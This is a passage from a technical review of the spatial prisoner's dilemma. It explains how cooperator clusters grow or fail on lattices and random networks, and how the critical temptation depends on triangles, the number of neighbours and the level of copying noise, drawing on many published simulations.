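After the second step, X is at risk of defecting again because its three defecting neighbours all earn more than it does, and it will copy any of them that it draws. Vukov and colleagues consider it very probable that Y switches before this happens, but the payoffs imply that Y switches first in only a quarter of attempts. Both players update equally often, and Y draws F one time in four, while X draws a defector three times in four.

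But a failed attempt leaves the founders no worse off than before. If X goes back to defecting, F, G and H earn 2 each again, and X or Y can try again. If each player updates once per step on average, and there is no noise and no other cooperator nearby, a founder takes an average of twelve steps to complete its second triangle. On average, it needs four attempts, each taking two steps to gain a recruit and one more to succeed or fail.

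Above T = 3/2, trying to recruit can break up the founding triangle. Y, at 2T, now earns more than F, so Y no longer copies F, and F copies Y if it draws Y. By the same reasoning as before, this happens before X returns to defection in a quarter of attempts. The triangle then breaks up, because F touches three cooperators and earns 3T, more than any of them can earn. Whether 2T exceeds 3 therefore determines both whether the cluster can grow and whether it survives its attempts to grow.

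Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, tested this threshold on the kagome lattice, a regular pattern of triangles and hexagons in which triangles also meet only at corners. At K = 0.01, cooperators vanished at about T = 1.5. Below this value, their share hardly changed with T, because each payoff comparison has the same outcome for every T between 1 and 3/2.

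### Where two branches meet

Repeated recruiting produces what Vukov and colleagues call a growing tree of cooperator triplets. A branch stops growing when it comes close to another, because a defector between them can exploit both.

On the kagome lattice, six triangles surround each hexagon. Suppose cooperators have filled four of these triangles in a row, starting from one root. A single defector sits at the corner where the two remaining triangles meet. It touches the cooperator at each end of the row and earns 2T, while these cooperators earn 2 each. Neither cooperator can convert the defector, and either will copy the defector if it draws it. Another recruit would not help, because the end cooperator would then earn 3, but the defector would touch three cooperators and earn 3T.

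Such rings are so rare on a large random network of triangles that a tree with a single root can keep growing for a long time. This is why Vukov and colleagues found more cooperation there than on the kagome lattice, although each player's immediate surroundings are the same in both networks. But a random start produces many roots, and their trees block one another even where the network has no short rings. The population settles when the gains from new triangles balance the losses where trees meet and the losses from noise, which breaks up triangles.

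Wu and Holme use the same blocking effect to estimate how many cooperators remain on the kagome lattice. They take a cluster of two complete triangles, which has five members, with eight defectors beside it and 14 more players one step further out. None of these 14 may cooperate, or a defector beside the cluster could earn 3T. If neighbouring clusters share the outer players, each cluster accounts for half of them, and the share of cooperators is

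5 / (5 + 8 + 7) = 1/4.

The simulations gave 0.256 and produced many isolated clusters of five. The estimate matches this value well, but it assumes that clusters stop growing at five members. An isolated cluster of this size could add another triangle by the same steps as before, so other clusters nearby must keep it small. The payoff comparisons alone do not explain why crowding should stop growth at five members rather than, say, seven.

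### Why a square block exposes its own founders

On the four-neighbour lattice, the smallest group in which every member earns 2 is a 2 × 2 block. As with the triangle, the defectors beside it earn T at first, and each can copy the block member it touches. If one does, this new cooperator raises the payoff of the defector next to it that faces the other member on the same side of the block.

| After one defector has switched | Triangles sharing corners | 2 × 2 block, four neighbours |
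|---|---|---|
| The recruit earns | 1 | 1 |
| The founder it copied earns | 3 | 3 |
| The defector beside the recruit earns | 2T | 2T |
| The founder facing that defector earns | 3 | 2 |

Only the last row differs. In the triangle network, both defectors are linked to the same founder, which has just gained a cooperating neighbour. In the block, the second defector is linked to a different founder, which has not gained one. This defector earns 2T and the founder earns 2, so for any T above 1 the defector keeps defecting and the founder may switch to defection.

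The odds are the same as for the triangle above T = 3/2. If nothing else changes, the recruit returns to defection before the founder defects in three attempts out of four, and the founder defects first in the other. This founder is hard to convert back to cooperation, because as a defector it touches two other block members and earns at least 2T, while neither of them earns more than 2. Each attempt to grow therefore puts the block at risk, even when the temptation is barely above 1.

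Under best-neighbour imitation with simultaneous updates, all eight defectors beside the block switch to cooperation in the same round, so none of them is left to exploit the new cooperators. The block fails under pairwise comparison because the defectors switch one at a time, and those that remain can exploit each new cooperator.

A longer straight side is safer. Its members, except those at the corners, already have three cooperating neighbours and earn 3. When one defector in front of them starts cooperating, the defector beside it earns 2T and faces a cooperator earning 3, as in the triangle network, so it can switch too if T is below 3/2. But if two new cooperators leave a single defector between them, that defector touches three cooperators and earns 3T, more than the 3 earned by the cooperator behind it, and the side begins to break up.

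In Wu and Holme's simulations, cooperators died out on the four-neighbour lattice as the noise approached zero, even at T = 1.02, but survived on the kagome and eight-neighbour lattices. Wu and Holme attribute the extinction to defectors with three cooperating neighbours, because cooperators almost always copy such defectors when noise is low.

### Invading a lattice of defectors

Starting with a single block of cooperators among defectors shows the expanding period without the random start. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) did this with the donation game on the eight-neighbour lattice in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*. Each player compared its payoff with that of one random neighbour and copied that neighbour's strategy only if the neighbour had earned more, with a probability proportional to the difference. Fu and colleagues report similar results with the noisy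 pairwise comparison rule.

The invasion had two phases. At first the number of cooperators grew very slowly, while their arrangement changed quickly as the block came into balance with the defectors around it. The cluster then spread outwards at a steady speed, so its area and the number of cooperators grew as the square of time until it reached the edge of the lattice. The mix of cooperators and defectors behind the advancing front already had its final composition.

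A cluster on a lattice grows quadratically because only players near the front can convert defectors, and the length of the front is proportional to the cluster's radius. A tree of triangles has a large share of its members at the tips of its branches, so it could grow exponentially as long as the branches do not meet.

When the cost of cooperating was below 6 per cent of the benefit, the invading cooperators spread as one connected cluster with strips of defectors running through it. Above 6 per cent, defectors split them into many separate, compact clusters. Even then, cooperators had on average at least three times as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. They made up more than half of the population until the cost reached about 10 per cent of the benefit. Beyond that their share dropped quickly, and at about 15 per cent every invasion failed.

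This limit corresponds to a temptation of about 1.18 and is well below the 25 per cent at which a 3 × 3 block stops growing under best-neighbour imitation in the same game. Comparing an edge member with the defector beside it therefore gives too high a limit when players look at only one neighbour at a time.

The size of the starting block mattered most near the cost limit for cooperation. Fu and colleagues ran 1,000 invasions for each setting, starting from blocks of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 15 × 15 cooperators. Small blocks often failed at costs where larger ones succeeded. As the starting block grew, the chance of success approached a sharp threshold at a cost of 15 per cent, with certain success below it and certain failure above it. A small block can therefore die out by chance at costs where cooperation would last once established.

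Under less favourable conditions, the clusters no longer touch, but the advance continues as old clusters split to form new ones. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with dynamic preferential selection*, describe cooperators close to extinction, drawing on earlier simulations by Szabó, Hauert and others. Compact clusters drift at random through the defectors. Occasionally one splits in two, two collide and merge, or one vanishes. Cooperators persist only if clusters split often enough to replace those lost when others merge or vanish.

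Wu and colleagues stress the role of a cluster's core, the cooperators linked to no defectors. A piece that breaks off can support its edge members if it has a core of its own, which a thin fragment lacks. New clusters therefore grow from fairly large pieces of old ones, whereas three players are enough in a network of triangles.

### How large must a cluster be?

Fu and colleagues measured an average cluster size of about 60 near the point of extinction and describe this as the minimum cooperators need to survive. Wang, Perc and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game*, give a similar figure of 76.18 for the four-neighbour lattice. They used the donation game on a 100 by 100 lattice, with noisy pairwise comparison at K = 0.83, a noise level taken from experiments with people.

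Both numbers are averages over the clusters present near extinction, not sizes below which a cluster must die. They give large clusters more weight, so they describe the cluster to which a typical cooperator belongs. Most cooperators live in large clusters, but many small clusters also exist at any moment. One arrangement that Wang, Perc and colleagues show, at a cost of 1.9 per cent of the benefit, contains 99 clusters, ranging from single cooperators to a group of 162. The weighted average is 70. Cooperators make up 19 per cent of the population, so the plain average is only about 19 cooperators per cluster.

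The typical cluster size near extinction also depends heavily on the copying rule. Wang, Perc and colleagues tried a second rule, under which a player compares the average payoff of the cooperators in its neighbourhood with that of the defectors, counting itself among its own type. On the same lattice at the same noise, the average size dropped to 6.61.

A cross of five cooperators shows why such small clusters can last. Payoffs are shifted so that a cooperator gets 0 from a defector and two defectors get r each, where r is the cost-to-benefit ratio. The centre then earns 4 and each tip earns 1. Under pairwise comparison at low noise, a tip copies any defector it is compared with, since all of them earn more than 1. Under the second rule, the tip compares the average of its own payoff and the centre's, 2.5, with the average for the three defectors it touches, 5/3 + 4r. It keeps cooperating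 if r is below 5/24, or about 0.21.

The centre supports its edge members here much as it does under best-neighbour imitation, because their decisions depend directly on its payoff. In the simulations at K = 0.83, cooperators still made up about 5 per cent of the population when the cost of cooperating was 22 per cent of the benefit, more than ten times the cost in the arrangement with 99 clusters.

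## How does the critical temptation depend on the number of neighbours?

A player with more neighbours can gain from more cooperators, but more defectors can also exploit it. Comparing payoffs across a single link gives a rough upper limit on the temptation that cooperators can withstand.

When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator earns at most k − 1, because at least one of its k neighbours defects, and the defector earns at least T from the cooperator. If T is above k − 1, the defector therefore earns more in every such pair. Under best-neighbour imitation, no defector then ever switches. Under pairwise comparison, noise still makes some defectors switch, but the cooperator in each pair is more likely to switch, so the number of cooperators falls on average at any noise level.

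On a chain, where each player has two neighbours, the limit is T = 1, so cooperators cannot gain ground anywhere in the prisoner's dilemma. With three neighbours the limit is 2, which the condition 2R > T + S already imposes. With four it is 3, far above the critical temptation of 1.073 that Szabó and Fáth give for the square lattice at K = 0.4. The limit is loose because it is calculated for a cooperator with only one defecting neighbour beside a defector with only one cooperating neighbour. Even if the defector copies this cooperator, it then has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, less than any defector beside it.

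Cooperators that cannot gain ground may still survive. On a chain under best-neighbour imitation, a run of three or more cooperators has a member that earns 2, so it holds as long as the defectors outside earn only T. A lone defector between two runs earns 2T and converts one member of each. Durán and Mulet, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, work out how many cooperators remain if a fraction p of players cooperate at the start. Their result can be written as

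p³(3 − 2p)(1 − 2p + 3p² − 2p³ + p⁴),

which is 14 per cent when half the players start as cooperators. It is the same for every T between 1 and 2.

### Thresholds at ratios of whole numbers

Durán and Mulet simulated best-neighbour imitation with the simplified payoffs on random regular graphs of different degrees. As T rises, a defector with s_D cooperating neighbours overtakes a cooperator with s_C of them at

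T = s_C/s_D.

For any temptation between one such ratio and the next, every comparison has the same outcome, so the same starting arrangement leads to the same sequence of events. As the temptation varies, the share of cooperators can therefore change only in jumps, and the degree determines where these jumps can occur.

As on the lattice, the cooperator and defector being compared need not be neighbours, because a player at the edge of a cluster may be linked to both. The ratio k/(k − 1), for example, comes from comparing a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours to a defector with k − 1.

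| k | Possible jumps between T = 1 and T = 2 | Number | (k − 1)²/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4/3, 3/2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5/4, 4/3, 3/2, 5/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 3/2, 5/3 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3, 7/4 | 10 | 12.25 |

In Durán and Mulet's simulations with four and five neighbours, the share of cooperators jumped at exactly the values in the table. The last column is their estimate of the number of jumps. Raising the degree from k to k + 1 adds about k/2 new ratios below 2, and summing these gives (k − 1)²/4. The estimate counts some values twice, such as 3/2, which also appears as 6/4. For large k, the number of distinct ratios is closer to 0.15k².

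Zhuk, Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting transitions in cooperation levels from network connectivity*, extend the argument to networks in which players have different degrees. They conjecture that, with the simplified payoffs, cooperation changes sharply only where T is a ratio of two whole numbers, neither greater than the largest degree. Many of these ratios produce no visible change. They also find that more randomness in copying smooths the steps into a continuous curve.

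### High, fluctuating and low cooperation

Durán and Mulet divide the range of temptations into three regimes. When T is below k/(k − 1), a cooperator with s cooperating neighbours earns more than any defector with fewer than s. The gap is narrowest between a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours, which earns k, and a defector with k − 1, which earns (k − 1)T, so if the cooperator earns more in this case, it does in all the others. Clusters grow until the remaining defectors have too many cooperating neighbours to be converted, and the share of cooperators settles at its highest level. Cooperators never take over the whole network, because a defector with k cooperating neighbours earns kT, more than any cooperator can.

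When the temptation is between k/(k − 1) and 3/2, the share of cooperators can keep fluctuating, depending on the starting arrangement and the particular graph. Above 3/2, a defector with s − 1 cooperating neighbours earns more than a cooperator with s, for every s of 3 or more. Cooperators then settle into a minority.

A random graph with four neighbours per node has no fluctuating regime, and its low regime begins at 4/3. Durán and Mulet found this surprising because the square lattice, which also has four neighbours per site, fluctuates between 4/3 and 3/2. They suspect that the difference comes from the lattice's spatial correlations, which a random graph lacks, but they could not derive it.

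The first threshold equals 1 + 1/(k − 1), so it falls from 1.33 with four neighbours to 1.14 with eight and 1.01 with 101. Even the best-placed cooperator has only one more cooperating neighbour than the defector it must out-earn. That is an advantage of a third with four neighbours (4 against 3) but only 1% with 101 (101 against 100), so a temptation barely above 1 cancels it.

Cooperators do not disappear at this threshold, or anywhere else below T = 2. Durán and Mulet argue that defectors can take over the whole network only if a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns more than a cooperator with k of them, which requires T to exceed k. Below that, a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate can protect them as the centre of a 3 × 3 block does, if there are few stray cooperators nearby. A small network may start without any such group, but a large enough one will contain a few. So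 this model strictly has no critical temptation below 2, only a series of drops that each leave fewer cooperators.

*Topological traps in evolutionary games* provides a test of the formula at k = 8, where cooperation should first drop at T = 8/7, or about 1.143. On a random regular graph, the share of cooperators was 91.7 per cent at T = 1.10 and 63.5 per cent at T = 1.15. The results for T = 1.05 and T = 1.10 match to the last printed digit, and the results for the four values from 1.80 to 1.95 also match one another. The formula predicts this because none of the ratios for eight neighbours falls within either range.

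The eight-neighbour lattice has the same list of ratios, but its cooperation falls only from 93.7 to 88.2 per cent at 8/7, and the heavy losses come at about 8/5 and 5/3. The number of neighbours therefore determines the temptations at which cooperation can drop, and the size of each drop depends on how the links are arranged.

The donation game has fewer thresholds. A cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, so it earns b·s_C − kc, while a defector earns b·s_D. The two are equal when

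b/c = k/(s_C − s_D),

so only the difference between the two numbers of cooperating neighbours matters. The formula of Zhuk and colleagues reduces to the same condition when all degrees are equal. In terms of the temptation, the thresholds are k/(k − 1), k/(k − 2), k/(k − 3) and so on. With eight neighbours, those below 2 are 8/7, 4/3 and 8/5. On the lattice, these are the values at which 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 blocks of cooperators stop growing and 3 × 3 blocks of defectors start to grow. The first threshold corresponds to a benefit of k times the cost, the same figure as in the rule for very noisy copying, although that rule has a different derivation.

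### Is there a best number of neighbours?

Under best-neighbour imitation, extra neighbours can help or harm cooperation, depending on the temptation. When T was below the first threshold, Durán and Mulet found the fewest cooperators on the chain. The share of cooperators rose quickly as the degree increased from two to six, and more slowly after that. At T = 5/3, cooperators became fewer as the degree increased. They explain both results by noting that extra neighbours give both cooperators and defectors more cooperating neighbours, which strengthens whichever type is already winning. With more than five neighbours, the final share of cooperators hardly depended on how many players cooperated at the start.

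Because the first threshold falls as the degree rises, adding neighbours at a fixed temptation eventually takes a network out of the high regime. The condition T < k/(k − 1) means k < T/(T − 1), so the high regime ends at 11 neighbours when T = 1.1, at six when T = 1.2 and at five when T = 1.25. This suggests that the best degree for cooperation is close to T/(T − 1). The estimate fits Durán and Mulet's simulations at T = 1.25, in which the share of cooperators rose with the degree below five neighbours, then fell slowly on average and fluctuated more.

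Tang and colleagues also reported in 2006 that cooperation does best at an intermediate number of neighbours. Dai, Cheng and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Degree on Cooperation in Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found resonance-like changes in the share of cooperators as they varied the degree on random networks in which each player had one of two degrees.

### How many neighbours are too many?

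In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, players choose how much to invest in their partners instead of either cooperating or defecting. Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli simulated this game in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their version, investing I in a partner lowers the player's payoff by 0.7I and raises the partner's by 8(1 − e^(−I)). Players update one at a time and copy the investment of the player with the highest payoff in their neighbourhood. Small random changes introduce new levels of investment.

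On a lattice of 70 by 70 players, Ifti and colleagues widened the square neighbourhood step by step:

| Steps in each direction | Neighbours | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 24 | about the same |
| 3 | 48 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.04, sometimes falling to 0 |

Larger lattices gave similar averages, so the limit depends on the number of neighbours rather than the fraction of the population they make up. On a smaller 30 by 30 lattice, chance fluctuations often wiped out investment at four steps, where it would otherwise have persisted.

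The value for eight neighbours agrees with the comparison at the edge of a cluster. In the donation game, a straight border of cooperators advances if the cost is less than a quarter of the benefit. If the same condition applies to each small increase in investment, investment should rise until 0.7 equals a quarter of 8e^(−I), which happens at I = 1.05. The close agreement may be partly luck, because real borders are irregular and the random changes also affect the average.

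Ifti and colleagues found very different limits on other networks. Investment disappeared at an average degree of about 20 on random networks, but not until about 150 on networks modelled on human acquaintance, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. Neither limit changed with the size of the network. They conclude that this clustering sustains cooperation. But the two kinds of network also differ in how much degree varies between players, so clustering may not explain the whole gap.

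These limits are high partly because the first small investment returns more than 11 times its cost, which corresponds to a temptation of about 1.10 in the donation game. With a higher temptation, cooperation would probably fail at a lower degree.

The number of neighbours a player meets may also differ from the number it can copy. When players met everyone within two steps but compared payoffs over a range half a step shorter, investment almost vanished, and at slightly larger differences it disappeared. (A fractional range includes each player in the outermost ring only with a certain probability.) Comparing payoffs over too wide a range was just as harmful. When Ifti and colleagues let players copy both ranges along with the investment, the ranges moved closer together and cooperation persisted.

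### Comparing with one neighbour only

Under pairwise comparison, the critical temptation may hardly depend on the number of neighbours. In *Prisoner's dilemma on directed networks*, Ferreira, Lipowski and colleagues (2016) linked each player to z others chosen at random. A player collected payoffs only from these z players and compared itself only with them, and the links did not have to be mutual. At K = 0.1, cooperators died out at a temptation of about 1.2 whether players had two, four or ten neighbours.

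With self-play, Ferreira and colleagues put the critical temptation close to 3 for any number of neighbours, z. It was 3.11 in their largest simulation, which had a million players and z = 4. Below this value, extra neighbours made cooperators rarer. Under the paper's high-noise approximation, cooperators take over completely only when the temptation T is below (2z + 1)/(2z − 1), which falls from 1.67 with two neighbours to 1.11 with ten. Above that threshold, the share of cooperators drops more steeply when z is large, but a small fraction survives until T is about 3.

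The number of neighbours affects the critical temptation so little because of the payoffs of the weakest cooperators. When cooperators are near extinction, their clusters are small and new cooperators join one at a time.

1. A new recruit has one cooperating neighbour, the player it has just copied. With self-play, it earns 2.
2. A defector linked to this recruit and to no other cooperator earns T. Its chance of copying the recruit depends on the payoff difference 2 − T.
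3. A cooperator at the periphery with no cooperating neighbours earns 1 from playing against itself. If the defectors it looks at have no cooperating neighbours either, they earn 0. Its chance of copying one of them depends on the difference 0 − 1 = −1.
4. Gains and losses balance when 2 − T = −1, which gives T = 3.

Without self-play, the recruit earns 1 and the cooperator at the periphery earns 0. The two differences are then 1 − T and 0, so the balance shifts to T = 1, below the 1.2 in the simulations. Neither calculation depends on the number of neighbours.

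The upper limit from the start of this section does depend on the degree. On these directed networks it is z without self-play and z + 1 with it, because a defector can copy a cooperator that has no link back to it. For z = 4 with self-play, the limit is 5, but the measured value is 3.11. A root cooperator surrounded by other cooperators can convert defectors at temptations up to 5, but when T is above 2, the players it converts earn too little to convert others.

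The critical temptation's insensitivity to degree also depends on setting S = 0. In the donation game, a cooperator pays the cost for every neighbour, so a recruit with only one cooperating neighbour has a much lower payoff when the degree is higher.

*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with such a cost on several lattices, using pairwise comparison with self-play. In its main model, each cooperator contributes once to a pot that it shares with its neighbours. The pot is multiplied by r and split equally among everyone in the group. Apart from a rescaling of the noise, this is equivalent to the donation game with b/c = r.

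At K = 0.001, the share of cooperators changed only where r was equal to the group size, k + 1, or to half of it. Converted to temptations in the donation game, these results are:

| Lattice | k | Cooperators take over below | Cooperators survive up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 4/3 | 2, in frozen clusters |
| Square | 4 | 5/4 | 5/4 |
| Kagome | 4 | 5/4 | 5/3 |
| Triangular | 6 | 7/6 | 7/5 |
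| Square with diagonals | 8 | 9/8 | 9/7 |

Among the three lattices with triangles, the critical temptation falls steadily as the degree rises from four to eight. Yet Flores and colleagues conclude that more neighbours favour cooperation on two-dimensional lattices. They compare lattices at the same value of r divided by group size, so larger groups receive a proportionally larger return. On that scale, at K = 0.1, the lattice with eight neighbours had the most cooperators and the honeycomb the fewest. When r was not divided by group size, lattices with more neighbours needed a higher r to sustain cooperation. Extra neighbours therefore help cooperation if the return grows with the group, but harm it if each link keeps the same benefit and cost.

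Even with the adjustment, the cubic lattice, with six neighbours, and its four-dimensional counterpart, with eight, did not fit the trend. *Phase diagrams for Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* similarly reports that, as noise approaches zero, cooperators die out on the cubic lattice but survive on the triangular one, though both have six neighbours. Among regular networks with four neighbours, Vukov and colleagues found the most cooperation at low noise on their random network of triangles.

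One result for pairwise comparison seems to favour large degrees without any such adjustment. *Pink-noise dynamics in an evolutionary game on a regular graph* (2023) reports simulations of 1,024 players on random regular graphs in which, for some payoffs, almost no players cooperated at a small degree but a fair number did at a large one. Part of this difference may arise because raising the degree at a fixed noise level K also makes payoffs influence copying more strongly. Payoffs add up over neighbours, so doubling the degree roughly doubles the typical payoff difference between two players, which has much the same effect as halving K.

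## Does noise help or harm cooperation?

On a network without triangles, cooperators need some noise to survive, but they die out if there is too much. Where connected triangles span the whole network, the critical temptation is usually highest at zero noise and falls as noise increases. The main evidence comes from two sets of simulations of pairwise comparison with the simplified payoffs. Every player has four neighbours, so differences in degree cannot affect the results.

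Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, simulated lattices ranging from 400 by 400 to 2,000 by 2,000 players. Vukov and colleagues then studied random networks with 40,000 to 4 million players. Both studies needed the largest populations close to the critical temptation, where so few cooperators remain that a smaller population could easily lose them all by chance.

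### A narrow window on the square lattice

On the square lattice, T_c rises from 1 at zero noise to a peak near K = 0.32, then falls back towards 1 as noise increases further. Several papers supply points on this curve:

| Noise, K | Critical temptation, T_c |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 |
| 0.084 | 1.03 |
| about 0.32 | 1.078 |
| 0.4 | 1.073 |
| 0.5 | 1.0655 |
| 1.151 | 1.03 |
| very large | 1 |

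The peak value comes from Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*. The value for K = 0.5 is the one Szolnoki and Chen (2021) quote for the square lattice in *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*.

The two entries of 1.03 come from simulations in which Szabó and Fáth held the temptation T at that value and varied the noise K. Cooperators died out when K was below 0.084. Above that, they coexisted with defectors, and as K increased their share rose and then fell, reaching zero at K = 1.151. At T = 1.1, cooperators die out at every noise level, because the curve never rises above 1.078.

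Even a small increase in noise, from K = 0.4 to K = 0.5, removes a tenth of the margin by which the critical temptation T_c exceeds 1.

### Growth by mistake

The random regular graph gives a curve of the same shape, with its peak near K = 0.37. It is easiest to see why noise helps on this network, because a defector beside a cluster is usually linked to only one of its members and earns T.

Suppose such a defector copies a cooperator that earns 2 or more. The new cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while its defecting neighbours now earn T each. Without noise, none of them will copy it, so the cluster cannot spread beyond it. It will go back to defecting the first time it draws one of them for comparison.

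With noise, one of the defectors may copy the recruit although the recruit earns less. The recruit then earns 2, more than the defectors beside it, and can convert others without a further mistake. But noise also makes cooperators that earn 2 copy defectors that earn T. At T = 1.03, the copying formula gives these probabilities when a player draws the neighbour in question:

| Noise, K | Defector earning 1.03 copies a recruit earning 1 | Cooperator earning 2 copies a defector earning 1.03 |
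|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | practically 0 |
| 0.08 | 41% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.32 | 48% | 5% |
| 1.15 | 49% | 30% |

Raising K from 0.01 to 0.08 makes the helpful mistake eight times as likely and adds almost no harmful ones. Above about 0.3, the helpful mistake is close to its maximum probability of 50 per cent, and more noise mainly adds harmful mistakes. This is consistent with cooperation peaking at an intermediate noise level, though the table leaves out what happens when clusters meet.

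Wu and Holme explain the peak on the square lattice in a similar way. Moderate noise makes cooperators less likely to copy the few defectors with three cooperating neighbours. Cooperators at the border earn more on average than the defectors there, and this advantage still affects whom players copy.

At very high noise that advantage disappears. In *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) analyse large random regular graphs on which copying is almost independent of payoffs. They show that the two players on a link between a cooperator and a defector have, on average over all such links, the same number of cooperating neighbours. The cooperator gains from belonging to a cluster, but the defector always has this cooperator as a neighbour, and the two effects cancel. With the simplified payoffs, the defector therefore earns T times as much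 on average, and T_c is 1, as in a well-mixed population.

### Noise where triangles connect

On the kagome lattice, T_c is 3/2 at zero noise and falls steadily towards 1 as noise increases. It behaves similarly on the random network of triangles that share corners. As long as T is below 3/2, clusters on these networks can grow triangle by triangle without the mistakes that noise causes.

Noise breaks up triangles in which all three members cooperate. When a member earning 2 compares itself with a defector earning 1.1, it copies the defector about once in 8,000 comparisons at K = 0.1, but almost once in ten at K = 0.4. A member that switches to defection earns at least 2.2 from the other two, which puts both of them at risk of defecting too.

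Noise can still increase the number of cooperators on the kagome lattice when temptation is low, even though it lowers the highest temptation at which they survive. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó found that for a temptation T below about 1.18, the share of cooperators has two peaks, one close to zero noise and a taller one at a higher noise level. Between 1.18 and about 1.4, only the peak close to zero remains. Above 1.4, any noise reduces the share of cooperators. Wu and Holme also found two peaks on both the kagome lattice and the eight-neighbour lattice.

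The second peak may arise because noise helps clusters that block one another. A defector between two branches earns 2T, while the cooperators at the ends of the branches earn 2, so without noise the defector never copies them. At T = 1.1 and K = 0.2, it copies them in 27 per cent of comparisons. At a higher temptation, the payoff gap of 2(T − 1) is wider and it copies them less often.

Having many triangles is not enough. Szabó and colleagues also simulated a lattice made of groups of four players, in which each player is linked to the other three and to one player in another group. Half of all pairs of a player's neighbours are themselves linked, compared with a third on the kagome lattice, but the T_c curve is almost identical to that of the square lattice.

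The payoffs show why triangles don't help here. Suppose all four members of one group cooperate and everyone else defects. One member, F, has its outside link to R, a player in another group.

1. F earns 3 and R earns T, so R copies F if it draws it. R then earns 1.
2. The other three members of R's group earn T each and have no link to F. One of them must copy R although R earns less.
3. R now earns 2, but the two remaining defectors touch two cooperators and earn 2T each. One of them must make the same mistake.
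4. R now earns 3 and the last defector earns 3T, so a third mistake is needed.

Meanwhile, R is likely to go back to defecting. On the kagome lattice, both defectors in the next triangle are linked to the same founder, and that founder earns 3 by the time the second defector decides.

### Longer loops

A defector can touch two members of a connected cluster of cooperators only if its links to them complete a loop. On the square lattice, when three cooperators form an L, a defector in the notch of the L touches both ends. It earns 2T, the ends earn 1 each and the middle cooperator earns 2. On a random regular graph, every defector beside a chain of three usually earns only T. A cluster that grows by mistakes therefore gives neighbouring defectors higher payoffs on the square lattice than on the random graph.

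Loops of triangles have the same effect on the kagome lattice, where branches of a single cluster can meet around a hexagon. Vukov and colleagues found more cooperation on the random regular graph than on the square lattice, and more on the random network of triangles than on the kagome lattice. This is surprising, because researchers first put the game on a lattice to let cooperators form compact colonies.

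At low noise, the random network of triangles had the highest critical temptation of the four networks. Above about K = 0.4, the random regular graph had the highest. Vukov and colleagues attribute this change to the harm done by loops of more than three links. That can explain why the random regular graph did better than the two lattices, but it doesn't readily explain why it did better than the random network of triangles, which has very few short loops apart from the triangles themselves.

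A more likely reason for its lead over that network is that triangles also help defectors. When a cluster recruits one of the two defectors in a new triangle, the other touches two cooperators and earns 2T. At low noise, the finished triangle lasts, which outweighs the defector's gain. At higher noise, finished triangles break up anyway, so cooperation does better on a network where each defector touches only one member of the cluster.

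### Must triangles span the network?

Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation survives as noise approaches zero only if overlapping triangles span the network. In other words, it must be possible to cross the network by moving from one triangle to another that shares a player with it. They and Vukov and colleagues tested more networks than the four compared above:

| Network | Neighbours | Triangles | Cooperators as noise approaches 0 |
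|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb lattice | 3 | none | die out |
| Square lattice | 4 | none | die out |
| Random regular graph | 4 | almost none | die out |
| Lattice of four-player groups | 4 | in separate groups | die out |
| Cubic lattice | 6 | none | die out |
| Kagome lattice | 4 | span the network | survive |
| Random network of triangles | 4 | span the network | survive |
| Triangular lattice | 6 | span the network | survive |
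| Square lattice with diagonals | 8 | span the network | survive |
| Body-centred cubic lattice | 8 | none between nearest neighbours | survive |
| Chain with second neighbours | 4 | span the network in a strip | die out |

The last two rows do not fit. Szabó and colleagues list the body-centred cubic lattice among the networks that triangles span. But each player's eight nearest-neighbour links run only between the corners and centres of cubes, so no three players can all be neighbours. Unless the simulations used other links, this lattice is a counterexample to the claim that triangles are necessary.

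The chain shows that spanning triangles are not always sufficient. Each player is linked to the two nearest players on either side, so any three players in a row form a triangle. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2007), in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*, simulated chains of 100,000 to a million players and found that T_c fell to 1 at zero noise. They attribute this to the chain being one-dimensional, because growing clusters cannot get around each other. The original conjecture covered only lattices of two or more dimensions and networks without a spatial layout, so this result does not contradict it.

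Noise has an even stronger effect on the chain than on the square lattice. At T = 1.03, where defection gives the higher payoff, increasing the noise takes the population from only defectors to a mixture, then to only cooperators, and then back to only defectors.

Vukov and colleagues then added random links between distant players, allowing nobody more than five neighbours. Once the added links amounted to about 4 per cent of the original ones, cooperators survived as noise approached zero. That threshold is uncertain by plus or minus 2 percentage points because populations take extremely long to settle when noise is low.

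Lattices with triangles also differ in how much they help cooperation. At K = 0.01, Wu and Holme found that cooperators vanished at about T = 1.2 on the eight-neighbour lattice, compared with 1.5 on the kagome lattice. At low temptations, however, the eight-neighbour lattice had the larger share of cooperators.

### Games played in groups

The conjecture applies to games between pairs of players. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, studied the public goods game, in which a common pot is multiplied by r and split equally among the group. Each player belongs to the group centred on itself and to those centred on its neighbours.

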